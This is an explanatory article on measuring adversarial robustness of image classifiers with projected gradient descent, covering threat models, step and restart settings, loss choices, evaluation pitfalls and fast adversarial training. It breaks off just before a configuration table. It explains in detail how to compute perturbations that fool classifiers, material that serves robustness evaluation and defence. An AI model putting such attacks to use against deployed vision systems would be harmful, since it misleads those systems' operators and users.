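# Measuring adversarial robustness with PGD: steps, restarts and attacks on the image

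## What a robust accuracy figure states

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. Much of the research is on image classifiers, where researchers usually measure robustness with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier wrong. The result is a percentage, called robust accuracy, reported with a label such as PGD-10 or PGD-50-10. Two papers can report the same percentage and label for quite different tests, because the label describes only part of the test.

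A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is negative, the classifier has made an error.

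An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, yet the model may give its wrong answer with high confidence. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this problem, more than a decade after Christian Szegedy and colleagues described it in deep networks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the model must have classified the original image correctly, since an image the model already gets wrong needs no attack.

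### The threat model

The "stated limit" in that definition is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The attacker adds a perturbation δ (one number for each colour value) to the image x, and δ must come from a set Δ of allowed perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the most widely studied kind of set, which contains every δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is measured by a norm, a rule that reduces a list of numbers to a single magnitude.

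The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many can change. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows every value to rise or fall by up to 8 levels on the original scale. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the other 3,071 values can change at the same time, each in its own direction. The result must still be a valid image, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0.

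The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Croce and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could use all of it to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and change all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. A perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Each of the two sets therefore contains perturbations that the other excludes, and passing a test under one norm does not mean passing it under the other.

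Budgets also differ between datasets. The RobustBench leaderboard uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports similar robust accuracy on the two datasets, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, but the budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet, a fourfold difference. Budgets are kept small so that the correct label does not change. Croce and colleagues take thresholds from the literature at which the true label should stay the same for every allowed perturbation, and they acknowledge that withstanding such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

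The limit ε can apply to the image before or after preprocessing, and the two scales differ. Many networks subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. Doldo and colleagues, for example, state their ε for the preprocessed image. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the preprocessed values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image, a quarter of what a reader would assume.

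The leaderboard assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute how changing each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access is the harsher assumption, and it suits a measurement because the result doesn't depend on anyone keeping the model secret.

The threat model must also specify where the change is made. A network turns the image, layer by layer, into internal representations, which are also lists of numbers, and an experimenter can perturb these as easily as the pixels. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) describes attacks on both. A limit of 8/255 means eight levels of brightness only when it applies to the pixels.

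### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. If c(x) is the class that the model assigns to image x, and y is the true class, then

robust accuracy = (number of test images with c(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ) ÷ (number of test images)

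Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. A model may get an image right under a million random perturbations, but if it gets the image wrong under one that an attacker has computed, the image doesn't count. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for corruptions that can occur naturally, where they average accuracy over the types and severities of corruption.

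The allowed set includes the unchanged image (δ = 0), so an image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The reported figure also depends on the denominator. If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and keeps half of its correct answers under attack, its robust accuracy is 40%, but dividing by only the correctly classified images gives 50%.

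### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Even if each colour value may take only whole levels, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or around 10^3780 candidate images for one small photograph. Checking them all would be unnecessary if the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the true label, were linear across the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a single gradient computation would then find the worst perturbation, but in general the loss isn't linear. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases.

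Researchers therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. If the attack finds a perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify an image x, anyone can check the result by confirming that δ lies within the limit and running the classifier once on x + δ. This proves that the image is not robust, whatever one thinks of the attack. If the attack finds nothing, the image may be robust, or the search may have been too short, badly tuned or misdirected by misleading gradients. All of these images count towards accuracy under attack, which therefore equals the true robust accuracy plus the share of images whose weakness the attack missed. Since that share can't be negative, the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack brings it closer to the true value.

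*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be. Pan and Yao trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than twenty methods and attacked them all with PGD of 10, 20 and 50 steps and with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The results below are for three of the methods, each averaged over three training runs. PGD-AT trains the model on adversarial examples that PGD generates anew at each training step. PGD-AT-WA also averages the model's weights over the course of training. FGSM-FUAP uses less compute, taking a single gradient step per training example.

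| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | PGD-AT | PGD-AT-WA | FGSM-FUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.35 | 82.36 | 80.64 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.35 | 55.05 | 56.35 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.74 | 54.28 | 55.85 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 46.31 | 54.17 | 55.75 |
| AutoAttack | 44.33 | 50.49 | 49.73 |

Each column reports the same models under different attacks. The robust accuracy of the PGD-AT models is at most 44.33%, so the ten-step figure overstates it by at least four percentage points. The size of the overstatement also differs between methods. FGSM-FUAP leads PGD-AT-WA by about a point and a half under 50 steps of PGD but trails it by three quarters of a point under AutoAttack. A small lead under a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that one model is more robust than another.

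Certified robustness gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. A certification method tries to prove, for each image, that no allowed perturbation can change the answer, and it counts only the images for which the proof succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between this certified figure and the accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound. According to Croce and colleagues, certified figures often fall far below the true value, especially when certification played no part in training, so their leaderboard reports only upper bounds. Doldo and colleagues add that certification takes a lot of computation, since it generally requires solving a difficult optimisation problem or drawing many random samples for each prediction.

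Strictly, the upper bound holds only for the images the attacker tried. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured accuracy under attack on a random 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. For a figure near 45%, sampling error with 1,000 images gives a 95% interval of about three points in either direction, so a one-point lead over a figure measured on a different sample is very weak evidence of greater robustness.

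### Reading a protocol line

PGD starts at some point in the allowed set, repeatedly shifts every colour value a little in the direction that raises the model's loss, and pulls back any value that has overshot the budget. Authors tend to compress its settings into one line:

PGD-50-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, α = 2/255

Wong and colleagues used these settings to test their CIFAR-10 models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion adopted the settings and call the attack PGD-50-10, for 50 gradient steps per run and 10 restarts, each from a new random point inside the allowed set. Under the norm and the budget, no colour value may end more than eight levels from where it began. The last item, α, sets the step size at two levels, so a value can cross its full 16-level range in eight steps, and 50 steps are enough to cross it six times. An image that withstands every run takes 50 × 10 = 500 gradient computations,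 and the full CIFAR-10 test set takes at most five million.

In general, PGD-k-r means k steps and r runs, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every run. This rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model is attacked on four images in two runs, and the first run fools it only on image A and the second only on image B. Accuracy is 75% in each run, but the correct figure is 50% because the model was fooled on two of the four images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states the rule explicitly, counting an image as robust only if no step of any restart produced a success. It writes the attack as PG(η, τ, ρ) instead, where η is the step size, τ the number of steps and ρ the number of restarts.

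Some papers write PGD-50×10 for PGD-50-10, which is equally clear. A plain "PGD-50" is ambiguous because it may or may not include restarts. Pan and Yao list PGD with 10, 20 and 50 iterations and mention no restarts in describing their protocol. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls its robustness evaluation PGD-20 but uses three restarts and takes the worst result for each image. *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation* (2019) defines PGD-N as an attack of N steps and then reports "the worst performance of 5 random initialization runs". That phrase could mean the worst outcome for each image or the lowest of five overall accuracies, which are different numbers, as the four images above show. The short label also omits the step size. The 2019 paper used a step of 0.03 with a budget of 0.031, so a single step covers nearly the whole budget, whereas each step in the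 protocol line above is a quarter of the budget.

Now and then the label doesn't describe the test at all. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues there is a row named PGD-7, and the 7 is the number of attack steps during training. The 45.80% in that row comes from the original developers of the method, who had tested their model with 20 steps and no restarts. It stands in the same column as figures that Wong and colleagues obtained with 50 steps and ten restarts, and only a footnote gives the difference away.

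## The PGD attack, step by step

An attacker with white-box access can calculate which pixels to change. Backpropagation, which is used in training to calculate how the loss changes with each weight, can also calculate how the loss changes with each colour value of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 slopes, which together form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To increase the loss, the attacker slightly raises the colour values with positive slopes and lowers those with negative slopes. PGD recomputes the slopes after every small step, whereas its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes them only once.

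### One full-size step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that ancestor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They treated the loss near the image as linear. If gᵢ is the slope for colour value i, a perturbation δ then changes the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and under an ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The sum is largest when every δᵢ sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of its slope:

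δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image, and sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Thousands of colour values each contribute to this rise, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, whose score is a linear function of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is not linear, so the slopes at the clean image may be wrong at the far corner of the allowed set. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. The smallest budget halved the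 classifier's accuracy, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32. An attack that took many small steps fooled the classifier more often within the same budgets, so FGSM was missing adversarial examples.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue, without needing a second attack, that a classifier's true robust accuracy must have been far below the 70% an earlier paper had reported under FGSM at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier has to give that grey image one label, whatever the original showed.

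Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on FGSM examples computed from the clean image. It reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. They attribute such failures to the model overfitting to the restricted set of perturbations used in training.

### The loop

Kurakin and colleagues' many-step attack, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM with a small step size and clips the image after each step. Mądry and colleagues identified this procedure as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising a function under constraints. They started the attack from random points and used it both to train models and to test them. The method is called "descent" because it raises the loss by descending on the loss's negative. For an ℓ∞ budget and pixel values between 0 and 1, one run goes as follows.

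1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to every colour value.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by the step size α and add them to δ.
5. Project δ back into the budget: change any entry above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
6. Clip x + δ to valid pixel values, so that nothing falls below 0 or rises above 1, and adjust δ to match.
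7. Run the classifier on x + δ. If it picks a wrong class, save the image and stop.
8. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the run has used all its k steps.

Steps 2 to 6 make up a single update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection and the clipping together. Kurakin and colleagues write both as one rule on the 0–255 scale. The code must measure the budget from the original image, because if it measured from the previous step's image, each step could add another α and the total change could grow far past ε.

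Each PGD step requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The label test in step 7 adds almost no computation because its forward pass also supplies the scores for the next gradient.

### A two-pixel example

Take a grey image with only two pixels, a budget of ε = 0.03 and a step size of α = 0.01. It is convenient to count the perturbation in steps, u = δ/0.01, so that u₁ and u₂ each range from −3 to 3. Suppose that the classifier has two classes and that its margin over the allowed set is

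m = c − u₁ − 0.5u₂ + 0.3u₂²

The constant c is the margin on the unmodified image, here 2.1. Both pixels are far enough from black and white that clipping never changes them. Raising u₁ always lowers the margin, but raising u₂ lowers it only until u₂ reaches about 0.83, after which the squared term makes the margin rise again.

At the clean image the slopes of m are −1 for the first pixel and −0.5 for the second, so the attacker should raise both. FGSM raises both by the full budget and lands on (3, 3), where m = 2.1 − 3 − 1.5 + 2.7 = 0.3. The margin is still positive, so the classifier is still right and the attack has failed. PGD from the same start, one unit at a time, goes like this:

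| Step | Slopes of m before the step | Move | New point (u₁, u₂) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −0.5 | up, up | (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1, +0.1 | up, down | (2, 0) | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1, −0.5 | up, up | (3, 1) | −1.1 |

The third step produces an adversarial example. After the first step, the slope for u₂ has changed sign, so PGD moves that pixel the other way. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it moves u₂ well past the useful range.

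The linear approximation predicted that the full step would lower the margin by 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. FGSM lowered it by 1.8 and PGD by 3.2. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) evaluates 42 pretrained image encoders using the same quantities: the clean margin, the drop predicted by the linear approximation, and the drops from one step and from many steps. It records the largest drop across the one-step result and the PGD endpoints, which is sensible because PGD is not guaranteed to end at a better point than FGSM.

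The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD can be large on real images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to be robust had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Why the sign, and what replaces it under ℓ2

Taking the sign discards the size of each slope. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this loses nothing in the linear approximation, because each colour value has its own budget. It also means that every colour value with a nonzero slope moves by exactly α, however steep the loss is. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose.

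Under an ℓ2 limit all the pixels share one budget, so the attacker should spend more of it where the slopes are steeper. The step then follows the gradient itself, divided by its Euclidean length:

δ′ = δₜ + α · g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y)

If δ′ is longer than ε, projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ′‖₂, which shortens the perturbation and keeps its direction. Clipping the pixels afterwards can't make the perturbation longer than ε, because it only moves values back towards the original image. The single-step version, which starts from zero perturbation and uses α = ε, appears in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

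In the two-pixel example, the first slope is twice the second. One ℓ2 step of length 3 from the clean image lands on about (2.68, 1.34), where the margin is −0.71. That point also lies inside the ℓ∞ limit, so FGSM missed an adversarial example that one step in a different direction reaches.

Code that uses the raw gradient, without taking its sign or dividing by its length, takes tiny steps wherever the loss is flat. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that detects adversarial inputs. They reproduced its evaluation, using 50 steps of PGD with unnormalised gradients, and measured a robust accuracy of 77%. When they restored normalisation and used 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%. They changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from each.

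### Cross-entropy or margin

The usual loss in step 2 is cross-entropy, the one that most classifiers minimise in training. It starts by converting the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient, which rearranges to

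∇L = Σ pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y), summed over every wrong class i

The gradient moves the image towards each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's current probability. When the model is very confident in the correct class, all these weights are close to zero, so the whole gradient shrinks.

In exact arithmetic this would do no harm to an ℓ∞ attack, because a slope of 10⁻³⁰ has the same sign as a slope of 10. But computers store numbers with limited precision. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the failures to rounding and to underflow, in which a number too small for its format becomes zero. Suppose there are two classes and a margin of 20. The wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and in 32-bit arithmetic the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that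 would lower the true class's score is then exactly zero, but the part that raises the other score remains nonzero. Somewhat above a margin of 100, that part underflows too. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixels stop moving, and the image is recorded as robust no matter how many steps the attack runs.

A model can be in this state without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but makes the probabilities extreme. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images each time. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the scores was enough to sharply lower the measured robust accuracy.

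Defensive distillation is the best-known example. This training method appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that it works by inflating the inputs to the softmax. After they shrank those inputs and made two other small changes, a standard attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images. Pintor and colleagues later reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 95% to 1% by taking gradients from the softmax's inputs instead of its output.

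The margin loss avoids the softmax. It is the margin with its sign reversed, and papers usually call it the CW loss after *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With two classes, both losses give the same gradient signs barring numerical errors, so the two-pixel example didn't need to choose between them. With more classes the signs can differ, because the cross-entropy gradient combines contributions from all the wrong classes, while the margin loss uses only the wrong class with the highest score.

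Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the margin loss. The margin loss does not give the lower accuracy on every model, though. Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% on their CIFAR-10 network with 30 steps on the margin loss, a point higher than with 20 steps on cross-entropy. Extreme scaling of the scores can also disturb the margin loss. Croce and Hein's DLR loss removes this weakness by dividing the margin by another difference of scores. An evaluator with enough compute for two runs should use both losses and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

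### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The loop above is untargeted, since any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack picks a class t and steers the image towards it. The code replaces the true label y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for t falls:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ, t)))

(The subscript t is still the step number.) Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack there may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

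The choice of goal changes what the percentage means. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, counts every wrong answer as a failure, so an evaluation that counts only images reaching the chosen class t will give a higher figure. Sometimes the narrower goal is the right one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

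Targeted steps can also be used to measure untargeted robustness. An attack on the margin loss follows whichever wrong class is currently strongest, and that class may be unreachable within the budget. Nine targeted runs on a CIFAR-10 image try every wrong class, and any misclassification counts as a success. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a classifier of handwritten digits, 40 targeted steps left 92.7% accuracy, slightly less than the 93.2% left by 40 untargeted steps.

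### Where the run starts and which image counts

With a zero start, PGD computes the first gradient at the clean image, and repeating the run with the same settings gives the same path, so restarts need a random start. A random start usually draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε and then clips the pixels. The 2022 paper *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* also describes small Gaussian noise as an option. An error on the clean image also counts as a failure, but a randomly started run may never visit that image, so the code has to test it separately.

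The end of the run causes more trouble than the start, because the last step can leave the attacker with a worse result. In the two-pixel example, a fourth step would move the point to (4, 0), and projection would return it to (3, 0). The margin would rise from −1.1 to −0.9. On another image, a rise of 0.2 could take the margin from just below zero to just above it, and code that tests only the last point would then report the image as robust.

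Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). All four returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. When they reproduced the evaluation of a defence that uses the k-Winners-Take-All activation function, PGD had found an adversarial example and then moved off it on 23% of the images. In 2025 Doldo and colleagues reported that the standard PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART still did not check for success during the run.

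Testing the label after every step fixes the error and usually saves time, since the attack can stop at the first success. On an undefended ImageNet model, with ε = 4/255 and a step of ε/4, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps. Keeping the point with the highest cross-entropy instead can miss a success, because a correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With ten classes, a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09 is right with a loss of 1.66, while one that gives the true class 0.4 and one wrong class 0.6 is wrong with a loss of 0.92.

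### Keeping ε in pixel units

Normalising an image by mean and standard deviation changes the scale of ε, so the attack should perturb the unnormalised image. The simplest way to arrange this is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML-Torch, does this for CIFAR-10. The images stay between 0 and 1 and a wrapper around the network normalises them, so the tutorial can set ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255 in ordinary pixel units. Backpropagation runs through the wrapper like any other layer. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* avoids the issue by training and attacking its models on unnormalised pixel values.

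The correct clipping range depends on the scale too. With the tutorial's mean and standard deviation for red, normalisation maps the range 0 to 1 to about −2.43 to 2.51, so code that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 destroys much of the picture.

Two checks on the finished images, both in pixel units, catch a budget or clip applied on the wrong scale. Every value must lie between 0 and 1, and the largest difference from the original image must not exceed ε. On images that survived a full ℓ∞ run, this difference should normally equal ε, apart from rounding. With the tutorial's standard deviations of about 0.2, a difference of about ε/5 suggests that the code applied the budget to normalised values.

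## The standard configurations and where they come from

The evaluator must choose the number of steps in the attack loop, the step size and the number of restarts. No theorem determines these values, and most papers copy them from an earlier paper, where they were chosen for that paper's own purpose, such as training a network with little compute or tracking its robustness from one epoch (one pass through the training images) to the next.

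### Seven steps to train, twenty to test

The step size of 2/255 that recurs in work on CIFAR-10 goes back to Mądry and colleagues. They trained their network on adversarial examples made with seven steps of that size, within a budget of 8/255. Training needs fresh adversarial examples as the network's weights change, so every extra attack step makes each epoch slower. They saw no benefit in restarts during training, since the attack draws a new random start each time an image comes up.

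For testing, they kept the step size but increased the number of steps to 20. Accuracy fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with 20, so testing with the training attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least four points. They stopped at 20 because other settings didn't lower accuracy much further. They only observed this on their own networks, so it may not hold for networks trained differently.

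### Ten steps to follow a training run

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten steps of 2/255 from a random start to study how robust accuracy on test images changes over a long training run. Mądry and colleagues had used seven steps in their training attack. On a large CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this drop in test accuracy robust overfitting.

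Rice and colleagues called the ten-step attack "good enough" for their purpose and said they didn't need the strongest one. That seems right, because they were studying an eight-point drop, and in the results of Pan and Yao given earlier, going from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by between half a point and two points.

Their tests also show that an attack with more steps is not always stronger. On one network, the ten-step attack lowered accuracy to 56.8%, while a 20-step attack from the developers of TRADES, a rival training method, lowered it only to 57.7%.

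### Why fast training called for a stronger test

Training on PGD examples takes several times as long as ordinary training, so Wong and colleagues wanted to replace the inner PGD attack with a single FGSM step. But Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. To show that one step was enough, Wong and colleagues therefore had to test their networks against a much stronger attack than the one used in training.

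Wong and colleagues took their attack settings from earlier work on "free" adversarial training, which gets the perturbation and the weight update out of the same backward pass, and added restarts. The result was the PGD-50-10 protocol described earlier. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples, changing only where the FGSM step starts and how long it is, and averaged each result over three training runs:

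| Start of the FGSM step in training | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy does not indicate which networks have failed. The two with no robustness have about the same clean accuracy as the others, and one of them has the highest in the table.

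### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plot a run in which it happens around epoch 13. Accuracy under FGSM jumps just as accuracy under PGD-10 collapses, so an evaluator who tested only with FGSM would think the network had become much more robust.

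Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because FGSM examples vary too little. With a zero start and a step of ε, FGSM changes each colour value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network never trains on changes in between and can learn to classify correctly only at those three values. As evidence, they ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that the perturbations lay between zero and the limit more often than on a healthy network, where they gather near the limit.

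A random start lets the attack reach perturbation values it would otherwise skip, unless the step is too long. A step of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 budget, so it moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the limit, wherever it started. A step of 10/255 leaves a calculated 37.5% of those values short of the limit, assuming a uniform start and ignoring pixel clipping.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that in a collapsed network, a short FGSM perturbation fools the classifier more readily than a full-length one. The full step overshoots the region where the network errs, as FGSM did in the two-pixel example, while PGD can stop inside it.

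Researchers disagree somewhat about why the random start helps. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy every ten batches near the end of training instead of once an epoch. Their successful run also collapsed, but it recovered within a few batches, too quickly to show up in end-of-epoch measurements. They then trained from a zero start, switching to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images suddenly dropped, and the network ended up robust. This is fairly good evidence that a network needs some way to recover and that a random start is only one such way.

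The random-start method isn't very dependable, either. Li and colleagues ran it with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and had to shorten the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255 to avoid a collapse. The 46.06% in the table came from a schedule of only 30 epochs.

Catastrophic overfitting is easy to confuse with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied. In catastrophic overfitting, the network has adapted to a weak attack, and a stronger attack fools it even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images the network hasn't trained on. An FGSM-trained network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still undergo the slower decline of robust overfitting.

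Detecting a collapse takes very little computation. Wong and colleagues found that running five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch was enough. By stopping training when this check detected a collapse, they kept 38.86% robust accuracy with the zero start and 40.38% with the 16/255 step, though clean accuracy was only about 71%.

Detecting that a network has collapsed takes far fewer than 500 gradient computations per image. The longer attack helps compare networks that have not collapsed. Results in papers on fast training often differ by only a few points, and a new method has to be tested in the same way as the earlier method it is compared with. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Li and colleagues, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli all later used 50 steps with ten restarts.

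### How far the original comparison can be trusted

Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training from a random start is as effective as PGD training. They list their 46.06% alongside 45.80% for PGD training and 46.33% for free training, but both of those figures come from weaker tests by other researchers. The test behind the 46.33% used 20 steps with ten restarts. According to the footnotes, neither network had the architecture that Wong and colleagues used. A weaker attack makes the older methods look more robust, while the difference in architecture could favour either side.

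The same table includes a fairer comparison. Wong and colleagues also trained their own architecture with seven-step PGD, using the same speed-ups as for FGSM, and it reached 50.69% under the full attack, more than four and a half points above the best FGSM result. Li and colleagues tested the same architecture using 50 steps and ten restarts, and measured 51.74% for PGD training and 46.14% for random-start FGSM training. FGSM training is much quicker, taking about 12 minutes against 69 in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, but on this evidence it gives a less robust network.

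FGSM training does produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming to compute the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Their PGD attack had given 97.53% and 97.66%, overestimates of less than one percentage point. The exact method was too slow for larger budgets or datasets, so these results don't show how close PGD-50-10 comes to the exact robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

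Li and colleagues also ran the short and long attacks on one CIFAR-10 network just after it had recovered from a collapse, because they worried that the PGD batches used in the rescue had only taught it to resist PGD. Accuracy was 40.22% under ten steps and 39.41% under 50 steps with ten restarts. The gap is small, but it comes from a single half-trained network, and the two attacks differed in both steps and restarts. Accuracy was lower still, at 38.68%, under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

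### The settings side by side

No single PGD setting has become standard since. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that reuses adversarial examples from earlier epochs, and they use three PGD settings. They train with 10 steps of 2/255, use 20 steps to choose among saved versions of the network, and report results under 40 steps of 0.01 with five restarts. They call this last attack PGD+ and credit it to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The 2026 protocols described earlier, from Pan and Yao and from *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, differ from the *MemLoss* protocol and from each other.

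The table below lists the main configurations for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns are calculated from the published settings. Total travel, kα/ε, is how far a colour value would move in one run if every step pushed it the same way, expressed as a multiple of the budget. The number of gradient computations is for an image on which every run fails.

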